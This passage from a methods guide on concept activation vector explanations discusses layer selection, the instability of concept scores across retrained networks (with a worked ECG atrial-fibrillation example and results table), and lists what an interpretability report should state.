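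An analyst should choose the layers before seeing any scores, then report the score and controls for each one. A single claim about the whole network needs the joint test or the correction for many layers described earlier. If the layers contradict each other, the analyst should report the contradiction as the result. In the melanoma classifier, for example, "ruler" scored above the random average in one layer and below it in another. The concept classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

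### Disagreement between retrained networks

Two networks with the same design and training data can reach similar accuracy while relying on different properties of the input, so their concept scores can differ. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that the random seed used in training can also make several other kinds of explanation inconsistent.

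*Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested concept scores by training a small network five times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The network's task was to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long heart recordings.

Their concepts were irregular timing between beats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three depths with 200 redraws. They built the vectors only from windows without atrial fibrillation, so that the vectors couldn't simply separate sick from healthy rhythms. In the original network, this precaution changed three of the nine results. One reversed, one became significant, and one stopped being significant.

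The table counts the results over all five networks.

| Concept | Depth | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ectopic beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ectopic beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 |
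| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Jennah and colleagues report that three combinations replicated, two were inconclusive and four reversed direction. Their rule for replication requires a significant result in the same direction in all five networks. One of the three, distance to rhythm change at the middle depth, was not significant in the original network, so the correct count is two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals.

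The reversals could mean that the five networks use the concepts differently, or that some of the concepts have no effect. With 200 redraws from the same recordings, an accidental effect easily becomes significant, and its direction would be random in each network. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole table. Five random directions all agree 6 per cent of the time, so chance would produce about 0.6 such cases in nine combinations, and the study found three, counting the non-significant result. Under either explanation, a significant score in one network did not reliably predict the direction of the effect in another.

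Whether a result needs to hold across retrained networks depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know what its own classifier responds to needs good evidence about that classifier, not about retrained copies. A claim that networks of this kind learn to use irregular timing needs evidence from several networks. Agreement among five is still weak evidence, because it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 55 per cent of retrained networks would give the same direction. If 20 networks all agree, that figure rises to 86 per cent. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, so it shows that reversals happen but not how common they are.

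### What a report should state

Nicolson and colleagues write that these properties "do not imply that CAVs should not be used", and that analysts can exploit them. For example, they built one vector for stripes on the left of a picture and another for stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector scored high, while the right-hand one often did no better than random concepts. This showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position.

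The reply is sound as far as it goes. A score for an entangled vector is still a correct measurement of how the output responds to that vector, and the mistake lies in attributing the response to the label alone. But a reader can only judge the label if the report describes how the analyst obtained the vector. It should state:

- the network, the class, the number of inputs scored, and whether the score uses the logit, the probability or a loss;
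- the source and number of the concept and reference examples, preferably with the images themselves, and the result with a second reference pool;
- the type of vector and how the analyst fitted it, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that stability also depends on the solver, regularisation, feature normalisation and stopping criteria;
- every layer tested, the reason for choosing it, and whether the rest of the network is affine from there;
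- what changed between redraws, the number of redraws and examples per run, and a plot of all the scores;
- the type and number of controls, the range of their scores, the test, and the number of combinations that the correction covers;
- the cosines with related concepts, and the classifier's accuracy on examples where the usual background or companion concept is missing;
- the number of separately trained networks, with the direction of the effect in each.
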